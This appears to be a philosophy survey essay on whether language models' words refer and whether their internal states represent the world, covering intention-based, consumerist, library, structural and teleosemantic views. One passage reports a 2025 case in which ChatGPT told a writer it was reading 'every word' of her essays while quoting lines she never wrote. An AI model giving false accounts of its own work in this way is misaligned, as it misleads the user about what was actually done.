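Pronouns work similarly. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses and either could own them, which gives four readings. Most readers assume that Maya is wearing them. If they first learn that Sita needs her red glasses to see far, they will probably assume that Sita is. Since the sentences are the same in both cases, Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that only the speaker's intention can determine the right reading. On their view, a model that produced these sentences without such an intention would not have said anything in particular.

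### From "bat" to every word

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the sentence "There is something in the boot" to answer the objection that most words are not like "bat" or "she". In Canadian English a boot is footwear, but in British English it can also be the storage space at the back of a car. Something has to settle which variety Sita is speaking, and they think it is her intention.

They then extend the point to all words. No string of letters has a meaning by itself, and any string could mean something else in another possible language. To use a word with its conventional meaning, a speaker must therefore latch on to one set of conventions. Speakers can't choose meanings at will, because they need some reason to expect their audience to understand. In Toronto, Sita can't use "boot" to mean part of a car if her listeners would never take it that way.

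A speaker's intentions need not be conscious, since a child can talk without having the concept of a convention. On this account, Sita has a separate concept for each kind of bat. If a thought containing her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat", that link is her intention to talk about the animal.

The argument is weaker when extended to all words than in the cases it starts from. It shows that something must connect a particular use of "boot" with one variety of English, but not that the connection must lie in whoever or whatever produced the word. A photocopy of a British car manual is in British English, although the photocopier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because Carson had intentions and the machine preserved her text. So a text's meaning may depend on intentions somewhere in its history,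 but they need not be the intentions of whatever produced the final copy. Whether a model's words refer then depends on how much the model preserves of what people meant.

### Why a model might lack the intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support their second premise with facts about how models work. A tokenizer splits text by how often letter sequences occur, not by which pieces have meaning. The same type of network can learn from proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its numbers identifies them as language. Training rewards only correct predictions, so if a model intends anything, it intends to predict the next token. They also argue that "bat" enters the model as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about.

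That last point is true only of the first step, because the model then adjusts the list of numbers to the context, as it does for "bank". Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, give the example of "racket", which training associates with "tennis" in some passages and with "din" in others. A model can therefore have different internal states for the two kinds of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still reply that two different lists of numbers do not amount to concepts of an animal and a piece of equipment.

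Stone and Stojnić also doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions, but for a different reason. Developers train chatbots to produce text that raters are likely to prefer, and this training is not guaranteed to favour conveying one particular message. Stone and Stojnić therefore reject the first premise to defend the view that chatbots' words are meaningful.

### How meaningless text could be useful

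If a chatbot's words refer to nothing, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold, they need to explain why people learn so much from chatbots. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and a model answers, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." In their view, "bat" refers to nothing here. But the reader in effect pretends that a competent English speaker wrote the answer, and takes "bat" to mean the animal because only that reading makes the answer relevant and true. They call the result *ersatz meaning*. The reader ends up with a true belief about bats, as if the sentence had meant something.

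This explains what the reader does, but not why the pretence works so well. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare a model's output to an accidental ant trail like the one at the picnic. Anyone who treated such trails as statements about bats would learn about bats only by luck. A model's answers are far more reliable because the people who wrote its training text used "bat" to refer to bats, and the comparison with the ant leaves out this history. One could accept this without calling the answers meaningful, since tree rings are reliable evidence of a tree's age but are not words.

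Stone and Stojnić add that critics of chatbots also need the chatbots' words to have meaning. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. It assured her that it was reading "every word", but quoted lines she had never written. Like the claim about Handelman's book, these statements can be false only if they mean something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that they are false on the reading people naturally give them. This is a roundabout way to describe a falsehood, as Stone and Stojnić complain, but it is coherent. A better test is whether the first premise holds for people.

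### Saying "rats" instead of "cats"

A quiz contestant who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae accidentally says, "Rats belong to the family Felidae." Stone and Stojnić point out that the contestant has said something false and would lose the point. But the contestant did not intend to say anything about rats, so "rats" had its ordinary meaning here without the intention that is supposed to give it that meaning.

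Stone and Stojnić explain slips of the tongue with psychologists' models of speech. A thought about cats activates several related words in the speaker's mental vocabulary, and the speaker says the most active one, which is occasionally the wrong one. In their view, the speaker has used whichever word this process selects, and that word's meaning comes from its history in the language. For example, English has two words spelled "racket". The one for sports equipment goes back to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the one for noise began as an imitation of a sound.

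The bat in the window is a good test of the two accounts. Suppose Sita sees a tennis racket in the window and, by a slip, says that a bat is stuck there. Stone and Stojnić can say that her mind selected the word for the sports bat, so she has said something false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have more trouble, because she has no thought about either kind of bat for the word to express. They could reply that she intends to speak English, but both words are English, so that intention doesn't determine which one she used.

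Stone and Stojnić can also explain the version in which Sita mistakes a cricket bat for an animal. Her mind selected the word "bat" that refers to the animal, so her sentence was false no matter how her listeners understood it. Intention seems decisive in that story because people usually select the word they intend.

On this view, a model that answers the question about flying mammals has used the animal word, because the internal state behind its "bat" is the one it developed from texts about wings and caves. If someone asks it for a short sentence and it writes "A bat is stuck in the window", its state may not clearly favour either word. Then there may be no fact about which kind of bat the sentence is about. This defect would not affect the answer about mammals.

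### Who is wearing the red glasses

Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of language also determine what pronouns refer to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", the referent of "him" depends on how the two halves of the sentence are connected. If Liz poked him because of the tickling, "him" is Phil. If the sentence lists two things that happened to Stanley, "him" is Stanley.

Stone and Stojnić argue that listeners do more than work out what the speaker probably intended. They cite an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." When "her" is unstressed, people hear this as a mistake about Reagan's sex. If they were only looking for a plausible intention, they would take "her" to be Thatcher, since that reading makes sense.

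In the red glasses example, the theory would roughly make "she" refer to Sita if the second sentence explains how Sita could see so far, and to Maya if it describes what Sita saw. But the two sentences do not show which connection holds. Stone and Stojnić treat the two possibilities as different underlying structures, each with a definite referent, so something must still determine which structure the speaker or model has produced. For a model, the rest of the text may determine this. If the text continues, "Without them she could never have recognised her friend", Sita is wearing the glasses. If it stops after the second sentence, there may be no answer to who "she" is.

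Hattiangadi and Schoubye would count that in their favour, but it does not support their whole conclusion. On all four readings, Sita saw Maya and one of the two women was wearing red glasses. If the other words have their usual meanings, uncertainty about the two pronouns does not change that.

### Intending to speak as others do

Mandelkern and Linzen reject a *thick* intention condition, on which speakers must intend a word to refer to whatever fits their main beliefs about its referent. They reject it because a student whose only belief about Peano is really true of Gödel can still use "Peano" to refer to Peano. On the *thin* version, speakers only have to intend a word to refer to whatever its history in their community makes it refer to. Even this would be too demanding if it meant consciously thinking about communities and reference, so they settle on an implicit intention that one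 could ascribe to a child.

Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models can have the intention that reference may require. Someone could argue that models cannot, because intending requires consciousness or goals of one's own, which models lack. But Mandelkern and Linzen warn against holding models to a higher standard than children, who refer successfully without a clear idea of a speech community.

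A thin intention would be enough for "Peano", but not for "bat", because the community uses that spelling for two words. It would also not settle whom "she" refers to in the red glasses example, since English speakers have no standing practice of using "she" for Maya. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make this objection, and it is a good one. Mandelkern and Linzen accept, in the case of "boot", that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, which could leave some of its words without a definite referent. They think the same is true of people on a smaller scale.

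The philosopher Jessica Pepp goes further and defends reference with no intentions at all. *Reference without intentions in large language models* (Pepp 2025) starts from the attacks on description theories by Kripke and the philosopher Keith Donnellan. Those attacks do not by themselves show that reference needs no mind. *What Determines the Reference of Names?* (Pepp 2016) had separated two older claims: that a name refers to something because the speaker is thinking of it, and that thinking of something requires a way to identify it. Kripke's man in the marketplace, who cannot tell Feynman from Gell-Mann, is a problem for the second claim, but one can reject that claim and still hold the first.

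In *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp distinguishes two sources of meaning. In *subjectivist* semantics, words get their meaning from the beliefs and intentions of the people who produce them. In *consumerist* semantics, they get it from the language, whatever its users believe or intend. Pepp holds that human language has both kinds of meaning, while models' language has only the consumerist kind. In her view, people who call a model's meaning an illusion are considering only the subjectivist kind.

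The language supplies two meanings for "bat" and a rule for using "she", but it doesn't determine which meaning of "bat" applies or which woman "she" refers to. If the surrounding text doesn't determine this either, one would expect a purely consumerist meaning, taken ready-made from the language, to be incomplete. The names "Peano" and "Madrid" depend much less on anything beyond the language to fix what they refer to.

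### Machines that work like libraries

Lederman and Mahowald ask how much about models can be explained without attributing beliefs or intentions to them. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written but have no ideas of their own. Lederman and Mahowald develop this comparison into *bibliotechnism*, the view that only agents produce words with *basic* meaning, and that everything a model writes has at most *derivative* meaning, like the words on a photocopy. Words can have derivative meaning even if nobody supervises the copying. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier and gets copied, the name on the copy still refers to him.

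Models write new sentences, however, so Lederman and Mahowald start with simpler machines and work up to models. The first machine copies single words at random from human texts. Because each word is a copy, its "Shakespeare" refers to Shakespeare. But if it prints "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence has no meaning as a whole, because the words came together by accident.

A second machine replaces the name in that sentence with another, giving "Plato was born in 1564". Perhaps nobody has written this before, but it is false, so it is meaningful. The machine copied the name from one place and reliably preserved the structure of a sentence from another.

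Preserving grammar is not always enough, since a sentence like "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a machine must also preserve *intelligibility*, the possibility that someone could understand the text by following the conventions of the language. Language models seem to do this, since they produce intelligible text when trained on it and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

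Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistics. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same sentences as English but very different meanings. A model trained on its writings would produce the same output as one trained on ours. That is true, but a photocopier would also make the same copy of a page whether it was in English or English*, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have the meaning of their originals. A copier can therefore preserve a text's meaning without detecting it. Their objection that a careless copy can lose the original's meaning is stronger. A model's "bat" also descends from many originals, some about the animal and some about the club, so the library view needs the surrounding words to determine which originals matter.

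### Marion Starlight

Names that a model invents are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name, and state facts about the person without revealing who it was. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but nobody had used it for him before, so the model could not have inherited its reference.

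In a second version of the task, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts, and describes it using the names. Those parts did not even exist until the model drew them. Lederman and Mahowald consider four places where human intentions could still come in:

1. *The raters who gave feedback during training.* But models without this training also produce text that seems meaningful, and Lederman and Mahowald expect that they could do the naming task well enough.
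2. *The developers.* A thermometer can display a temperature nobody has ever thought about, because its makers intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* similarly relies on what designers intend. But two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if the names referred only in the first team's model.
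3. *The user who wrote the prompt.* But a random process could produce the same prompt, and the model's answer would seem no less meaningful.
4. *The reader.* Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option, but it is too generous. Suppose a species of frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before rain. Listeners could use it to predict the weather, but the frogs would not be speaking English.

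Stone and Stojnić deny that the model needs an intention here. They imagine a friend who draws a rooster and a frog and says, "Ted is the rooster and Fred is the croaker", but meant to name them the other way round. They say Ted is still the rooster. Similarly, if a friend has the politician Paul Barras in mind but misremembers his life and describes Robespierre's under the name "Marion Starlight", they say the name refers to Robespierre.

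The drawing is the more convincing example. Many people would say that the second friend was talking about Barras and got his life wrong, just as people who misattribute a proof to Gödel are still talking about Gödel. The facts GPT-4 gave also may not single out one person. Louis Antoine de Saint-Just was also on the Committee and was guillotined on the same day as Robespierre. If only the text can determine who "Marion Starlight" refers to, the name may not have a definite referent.

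The drawing also suggests that new names can depend on old words. Kripke allowed that someone could introduce "Neptune" by describing the planet. If "rooster" has inherited its reference, the sentence "Ted is the rooster" already identifies which part of the picture is Ted. It remains disputed whether a sentence can introduce a name when nobody intends it to.

Lederman and Mahowald point out that the difficulty disappears if models have beliefs, desires and intentions, because models could then name things as people do. To show how this might be true, they appeal to *interpretationism*, the view that something has such attitudes if and only if they explain its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions in many situations and is easy to use. Supposing that an apple wants to reach the ground doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict from gravity, so apples have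 no wants. But if someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, the model may go on to say that Lu reads French and holds office hours. The easiest way to predict this is to suppose that the model believes what it was told. On this view, having beliefs does not require consciousness.

They regard coined names as some evidence, but not proof, that models have attitudes. They also have some sympathy for keeping the library view and denying that coined names mean anything. To test whether GPT-4 intended to name Robespierre, one could restart the conversation many times from just after it introduced the name, and ask each time who Marion Starlight is. If the answer were sometimes Robespierre and sometimes Saint-Just, a settled intention would not be a good explanation.

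Even consistent answers would not persuade Hattiangadi and Schoubye. They think an intention consists in a link between a concept and what a speaker says, so a pattern in behaviour is not enough. The disagreement over their second premise is therefore partly about what an intention is.

### Words that refer and speakers who refer

Kripke distinguished what a speaker refers to from what the speaker's words refer to. In an example from Stone and Stojnić, a doctor points at Room 9 and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." He is referring to Mary, but Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the nurse gives Jane the medication. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed his instructions, because his word "she" refers to Jane.

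Several defenders of models make claims only about the models' words. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model itself refers to anything. Stone and Stojnić argue that the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is true when the chatbot Claude produces it, but set aside whether Claude itself means this.

The referential theory of meaning is about words, so it requires only that words refer. A model that never performs an act of referring is therefore not a counterexample. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion would not refute the theory either, because on their view a model's words lack meaning as well as reference.

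People's acts of referring still matter to the origin of words. Pepp observes in an earlier paper that a convention for referring is a convention of using an expression to refer to a certain thing, in a sense of "refer" that does not itself depend on convention. People have long used "Madrid" to refer to Madrid, so the word already has a referent when a model uses it. No one had used "Marion Starlight" to refer to anyone before the model wrote the name. If the name refers to nobody and readers still understand sentences containing it, it raises the same problem as "Pegasus".

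## Whether a model's internal states are about the world

Even if a model's word "Madrid" refers to the city because of how people have used it, the lists of numbers that make up the model's internal states might not be about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière base another defence of the models on these states. They argue that if the states are about the world and help produce the model's sentences, the sentences have a meaning that doesn't depend on any reader.

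It is hard to explain how a list of numbers could be about a city. On a *structural* account, a model's states are about things in the world because the relations among the states match those among the things. On a *functional* account, the states are about whatever training selected them to carry information about.

### Matching words without a dictionary

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) gives the latest version of a structural account he has defended since 2022. He thinks the arrangement of many embeddings matches the arrangement of the things they stand for, but he doesn't think the embedding of "dog" by itself has anything in common with a dog. His main evidence is that researchers can match the words of two languages using only the arrangement of their embeddings.

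Suppose that the distance between embeddings of English words is 2 for "dog" and "cat", 7 for "cat" and "car", and 8 for "dog" and "car". Someone who knows no German has embeddings made from German text, where the distance is 2 for "Hund" and "Katze", 7 for "Katze" and "Auto", and 8 for "Hund" and "Auto". Only one of the six ways to pair the English words with the German ones keeps all the distances the same. It pairs "dog" with "Hund" because each has distances of 2 and 8 from the other two words in its language.

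Real embeddings never match exactly, and there are too many words to try every pairing. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017), Alexis Conneau, Guillaume Lample and colleagues used two networks. One rotates the whole set of English embeddings, and the other is trained to distinguish the rotated embeddings from Spanish ones. The first adjusts its rotation until the second can hardly distinguish them. The proposed translation of an English word is the Spanish word nearest to it after the rotation. With embeddings learned from Wikipedia and no dictionary, the method correctly translated about 82 percent of the English test words into Spanish, 74 percent into German and a third into Chinese. It failed almost completely for Finnish in a later test, although an improved method correctly translated about a third of the Finnish test words.

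Rishi Jha and colleagues did something similar in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), with models that turn a whole passage into one list of numbers. They converted one model's lists into another's without training on matched pairs. At best, a converted list had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the second model's own list for the same passage, and the method matched over 8,000 shuffled lists without a mistake.

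Søgaard argues that such matching would be impossible if models learned only how expressions relate to one another. But those relations seem to be enough. Suppose again that a computer invents a text using made-up words such as "zilp" and "morv", and that someone then replaces every word in it with a new string. The two texts give the same arrangement of embeddings, so one can match their words perfectly, though neither text is about anything. English and Spanish, by contrast, match because their speakers live in the same world and write about many of the same things. Their matching is good evidence that the world has shaped both arrangements. But the result is an English–Spanish dictionary, which doesn't connect "dog" or "perro" with dogs.

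Søgaard partly allows for this by distinguishing two kinds of reference. *Weak* reference connects words with representations of the world, such as the numbers a vision model computes from photographs or measurements of brain activity, while *strong* reference connects words with the world itself. He claims evidence for the weak kind, and points out that people generally have access to the world through representations too. That may be so, but on a referential theory "dog" stands for dogs, not for pictures of them.

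### A pig, a pot and the Moon

An argument in Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) seems to rule out strong reference by structure alone. It works even in a world that contains only a pig called Porky, a pot and the Moon. The table shows the ordinary assignment of referents and a rival one, which replaces the pig with the pot, the pot with the Moon, and the Moon with the pig.

| Expression | Ordinary assignment | Rival assignment |
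|---|---|---|
| "Porky" | the pig | the pot |
| "the pot" | the pot | the Moon |
| "the Moon" | the Moon | the pig |
| "grunts" | applies to the pig | applies to the pot |
| "is larger than" | the order Moon, pig, pot | the order pig, pot, Moon |

"Porky grunts" is true on both the ordinary assignment and the rival one, where "Porky" refers to the pot and "grunts" applies only to the pot. "The Moon grunts" is false on both, because "the Moon" refers to the pig on the rival assignment. "The Moon is larger than Porky" is true on both, because on the rival assignment "is larger than" applies to the pig and the pot, in that order.

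This method works for any swap of the names' referents. We adjust each predicate so that it applies to the replacements of the things it used to apply to. Every simple sentence then keeps its truth value, and so does every sentence built from simple ones with words like "not" and "if". Putnam showed that the method works for every possible situation at once, so Lewis's intensions don't remove the problem either.

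A model could therefore learn every true sentence about this world and still find no reason in those sentences to connect "Porky" with the pig. The rival assignment is absurd, because nobody uses "grunts" for a silent pot, but the sentences themselves don't show this. Something about how people use the word, or about the difference between grunting and being a pot, excludes the rival assignment.

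The mathematician Max Newman made a related objection to Russell in 1928. Russell had written that our knowledge of the physical world beyond our perceptions is knowledge of its structure. Suppose someone tells us that three things are related like people in a queue, with one ahead of both the others and a second ahead of the third. Any three things are related in this way. For a violin, a pebble and Mars, the list of pairs "violin–pebble, violin–Mars, pebble–Mars" is a relation with that structure. Unless the speaker specifies which relation they mean, we learn only that there are three things. Russell wrote to Newman and conceded the point.

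Søgaard replies to Newman in a footnote, arguing that matches between a model and what its words refer to are not trivial because cosine similarity, the measure of closeness among embeddings, is fixed in advance. This is a good answer when both sides of the match are sets of lists of numbers, as when researchers compare a language model with a vision model, because they can't choose a convenient relation on either side. But things like pigs and pots have no cosine similarity, so to compare embeddings with them, someone must first choose which relations among them matter. The reply therefore supports weak reference much better than strong reference.

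### What it took to read Linear B

Barenholtz's tablets, which an algorithm could continue but nobody could read, have a real counterpart in tablets written in a script called Linear B. Archaeologists began finding these at Knossos in Crete in 1900, and later found more at Pylos on the Greek mainland. Nobody could read them for half a century. In the 1940s the American scholar Alice Kober showed from the signs alone that the words changed their endings, as Latin words do. The English architect Michael Ventris then arranged the signs in a grid, where those in the same row probably shared a consonant and those in the same column probably shared a vowel. He could do much of this without knowing what any of the signs sounded like.

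In 1952 Ventris tried some guesses based on evidence from outside the grid. Certain words appeared only on tablets from Crete, so he supposed that they named Cretan towns. A related script from Cyprus, which scholars could already read, suggested sounds for a few signs. If one word was *a-mi-ni-so*, for the harbour town of Amnisos, he knew the values of its signs and could use the grid to work out others. Another word then came out as *ko-no-so*, or Knossos, and many more turned out to be an early form of Greek. A tablet from Pylos soon confirmed this, because his values gave *ti-ri-po-de* for a word beside a drawing of a tripod.

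Because the grid captured the script's internal structure, a few correct guesses were enough to decipher most of it, much as Patel and Pavlick suggest that a little data could ground a whole arrangement of words. But Ventris still needed the names of real towns, a readable script and a known language. For decades scholars could sound out much of Linear A, an older Cretan script, but couldn't understand it because they knew no language that fitted it.

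Linear B also shows that discovering what a sign refers to is different from making it refer to that thing. The scribe's word for a tripod referred to tripods even during the centuries when nobody could read it. Ventris needed the towns to find out what the signs already stood for. A structural account has to do more than Ventris did, because it must explain what makes a state about one thing and not another.

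### How many matches are left

A structuralist can answer that few pairings fit a rich, uneven structure. If "dog", "cat" and "car" were all 5 apart, all six pairings with the German words would fit. If two of the distances were 8 and the third was 2, two pairings would fit. If the distances were 2, 7 and 8, only one would. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of words at very uneven distances, so a wrong pairing should produce errors almost everywhere.

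This is a convincing explanation of why unsupervised translation works. As an answer to Putnam, it assumes that the relations among things in the world are real likenesses and not relations adjusted to fit. Lewis defended such an assumption in the 1980s, arguing that some properties are more natural than others and that words tend to refer to the more natural ones. On this view, grunting is a better candidate than the rival property that belongs only to the pot. Even so, structure alone would not determine reference, because naturalness is a fact about the world and not about the arrangement of words. And some rivals, such as H₂O and XYZ, are equally natural and would fit the same place in the arrangement.

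Another, older objection is that likeness usually runs in both directions, whereas representation does not. Italy resembles a map of Italy but doesn't represent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists this among the perceived weaknesses of similarity theories that led philosophers to look for causal ones.

Søgaard responds to such worries by adding a condition from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. A likeness counts only if the system relies on it and it directly explains why the system does well at its task. Søgaard thinks models meet this condition. They use distances and directions among embeddings to draw inferences, and several studies have found that models perform better when their structure is closer to that of other languages or of knowledge bases.

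This improves the account by giving a reason to care about some relations and ignore others, but we now also need to know what counts as doing well. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses Shea's proposal that an outcome is a success if outcomes of that kind helped, in the past, to create or reinforce the behaviour that produced it. For a language model, the obvious candidate for such a past is its training. If structure needs a history of success to pick out what it represents, the next question is how much that history could determine by itself.

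### What a heart is for

Functional accounts usually start from the possibility of error. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) gives the example of a state in an animal's brain that dogs regularly cause and that a horse in poor light sometimes causes too. The paper asks what makes the state represent a dog and not a horse. If the state represented whatever caused it, the animal would not be making a mistake when a horse caused it.

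Teleosemantics, the view that a state represents what it has the function of tracking, uses the biological idea of function to explain how a state can misrepresent. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Its function is to pump, because pumping helped animals survive and reproduce, which explains why hearts exist today. A heart that fails to pump is still a heart, but a defective one. Similarly, a toad has a visual state that makes it snap at passing insects. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) say in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that this state represents small, dark, moving objects, because toads with such states were better at catching flies. If the state occurs when no such object is there, the toad has misrepresented its surroundings.

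The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which Coelho Mollo and Millière published in February 2026, applies this view to language models. They require two things for an internal state to be about something in the world:

1. The state carries information about the thing because of a chain of causes, which may be long and indirect.
2. A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information.

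This is also why they consider only referential grounding relevant here. The other four senses each link a word to something else, such as a visual representation, another word or a database entry, and someone still has to explain what makes that second item about the world. Harnad's solution faces the same question, since a detector for horses needs some connection with horses that allows it to be right or wrong about them.

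Goldstein and Levinstein describe training as a kind of artificial selection, but note one large difference from evolution. Mutations are random, whereas training moves each weight in a direction that reduces the error. This difference doesn't seem to matter here, because a trait's function depends on why the trait has persisted, and Shea counts both natural selection and learning from feedback among the processes that can explain this.

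### Text, raters and a board game

Coelho Mollo and Millière think text meets the first condition fairly easily. People write about what they see and do, so text carries traces of the world, even in its order. Caesar's "I came, I saw, I conquered" lists three events in the order they happened. The model is connected to the world through other people, as most of us are when we think about enriched uranium.

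The second condition is harder to meet, because next-token prediction selects states for predicting text. Their main argument therefore relies on later training with human preferences. In their simplest example, people compare a model's answers only on truthfulness. States that help the model produce true answers persist because they carry information about the world, and on their account, these states acquire the function of carrying it. The model can still make mistakes, because a state can fail to perform its function, just as a heart can fail to pump blood.

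They also argue, more tentatively, that prediction alone is sometimes enough. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so tracking the situation may be a more efficient way for a model to predict text than memorising the descriptions. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a view of the board. Many sequences of moves lead to the same position, and the model developed internal states that record whether each square is empty, "mine" or "yours". When Neel Nanda and colleagues changed a square from "yours" to "mine" inside the model, its predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. So the model uses these states to predict moves, which a probe alone could not have shown.

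Othello is an unusually favourable case because its rules are fixed and the position can be worked out from the list of moves alone. Suppose two people play on a wooden board and one of them writes down a wrong move. The model's states will match the position given by the list, not the one on the board. One can call this a misrepresentation of the board or a correct representation of the game on the list, and training doesn't clearly favour either description. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that ordinary text is messier than a game, and claim only that prediction may ground a model's states in limited areas.

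Third, a model might acquire such functions while someone is using it. When a prompt contains several worked examples, the model seems to identify their common task and adjust its answers accordingly, without any change in its weights. If the examples pair colour words with positions in a colour space, success depends on facts about colour. However, the adjustment lasts only as long as the conversation, which is probably too brief to give a state a function.

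### Cameras and robot arms

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's internal states to be about the world. A model can do without them if the right kind of training on text is enough, and adding them may not help because extra input doesn't by itself give a state a function.

SayCan, a robot system from 2022, illustrates the second point. A language model breaks a spoken instruction into simple steps, and a separate controller moves the robot. Nobody trains the language model on whether the robot succeeds, so giving it a body doesn't change its states or the reasons it has them. In a 2026 post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that learn from images, movements and instructions together. By contrast, some of these models' states persist because they help the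 robot bring about a result in the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's treatment of images is less convincing. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learned by matching pictures with their captions, and they doubt that it is grounded because it was selected only for matching. But Othello-GPT was selected only for predicting moves. If a state that tracks the board can gain a function because it helps with prediction, a state that responds to dogs in photographs could gain one because it helps with matching captions. People wrote those captions because there were dogs in front of the camera. The claim that a model can be grounded without a camera doesn't depend on this comparison.

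### Two identical models

If human feedback is what grounds a model, chatbots may differ in kind from the models they are built from. The philosopher Patrick Butlin gave chatbots a special place in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021), on the ground that they rely heavily on what people tell them. According to Søgaard, Butlin has three criteria for whether a system shares our concepts:

- It defers to experts. If it learns that experts don't count whales as fish, it stops treating them as fish.
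- It treats repeated uses of a word as being about the same thing, without having to discover this, as astronomers had to for the morning star and the evening star.
- Its states vary with the things in question.

Søgaard replies that ordinary language models already meet all three if we count the people who wrote their training text as experts. Training a model to predict text penalises it for grouping whales with fish when biologists write otherwise. Søgaard seems right about the kind of deference involved, though a chatbot can also respond to a correction that nobody had written down before.

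Grindrod finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" should decide whether a model's states are about anything, since models were already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system's impressiveness doesn't show whether its states are about the world. Simple animals have such states, and a complicated system might produce excellent text without them.

Søgaard sharpens the worry by supposing that a base model already answers so well that training on feedback changes none of its weights. The result is two identical models, only one of which has a history of feedback. If only feedback can ground a model, then only that one has states that are about the world. Once people have copied both files many times, nobody can tell from a copy whether its states are about the world, which Søgaard calls absurd.

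Coelho Mollo and Millière accept something very close to it. They discuss a model that gets its weights by chance and is identical to a fully trained one. This is a version of Donald Davidson's *Swampman*, a perfect copy of a person that lightning creates from a swamp. In their view, the accidental model's states are about nothing, because it has no history that makes some of its answers successes and others failures. If the trained model has had ordinary training on text, they say, its states can be about the world only as far as prediction alone could make them so.

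The result is less strange than Søgaard suggests. Coelho Mollo and Millière make no claim about understanding, though he describes the result as one copy understanding language and another not. Identical things often differ in meaning because of their origin. The letters "gift" mean poison on a German bottle and a present on an English label. Externalists already hold that models trained on Earth and on Twin Earth could be identical yet write about different liquids.

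The view has a drawback, however. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a good theory of what a network's states mean should help us predict what happens when we alter those states. Identical models respond identically to every alteration, so knowing the content of the trained model's states doesn't improve these predictions. That content might still explain why the states are there, as the function of a heart explains why animals have hearts.

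Søgaard concludes that both internal structure and external history matter. He imagines two models trained on the sentence "Benny slams the door". One learns to connect "door" with "slams", and the other connects it with "Benny". Their histories are the same, but the first seems to have learned more about doors. He suggests that colour words may depend mostly on structure and proper names mostly on history. Combining the two accounts fits the evidence better than either alone. But the example shows only that structure affects what a model has learned about doors, not whether its internal states are about doors, since a child who has drawn the wrong conclusion about doors can still be thinking about them.

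### When the raters are wrong

Human raters can reward only what they believe to be true, whereas the argument from human feedback requires them to reward what is true. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, argues on similar grounds that the states of a model trained only on text represent which words occur together, and that further training shifts them toward representing human beliefs instead of the world.

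Suppose raters judge answers to 100 questions and are mistaken about five of them. A model whose states follow the raters' beliefs gets 100 rewards, five more than a model whose states follow the facts. Selection therefore favours the model that follows the raters' beliefs. If a state represents whatever explains its success, it more plausibly represents what people believe than what is true.

A defender could reply that toads have the same problem. A toad will also snap at a small dark pellet, and philosophers still disagree about whether its visual state represents flies, food or small dark moving things. But the comparison helps the critics, because a model gets the full reward for pleasing a mistaken rater, whereas a toad gains nothing from swallowing a pellet, which means that only the flies explain why toads have the state.

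One could say that the raters' beliefs are about the world, and that most of them are true because the raters have looked. The facts then explain the model's success indirectly, in 95 cases out of 100. Whether that is enough depends on how directly a thing must figure in the explanation for a state to be about it, and teleosemantics has no agreed answer. The problem disappears when a program does the checking. If a computer runs the code a model writes, a mistaken belief about whether the code works brings the model no reward. The functional account is therefore strongest for states about code and calculation, though few people had their strongest doubts there, and weaker for states about things like coffee.

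### A map of Earth on Mars

In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (published online in May 2026 in a journal issue dated 2023), Florin Cojocariu objects to the whole comparison with animals. A frog that misses flies goes hungry, so the world selects the frog's states, and for the frog's benefit. Text and raters select a model's states for producing acceptable language. In Cojocariu's view, the model has only a secondhand connection with the world, through the raters.

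He adds that a fly controls the frog's visual state from moment to moment, so the state stops if the fly leaves. Fires are among the distant causes of a model's state for "fire", but no present fire affects it. He compares the model to a computer-generated picture of a cat, which looks just like a photograph although no cat was ever in front of a camera.

Moment-to-moment control is too strict a test, because it would exclude most human thoughts. For example, nothing about Napoleon controls a historian's thoughts about him today. Cojocariu could answer that historians build such thoughts on earlier encounters with people and places, which is close to what Harnad says about zebras. The disagreement is then again about whether every speaker needs a base vocabulary of their own.

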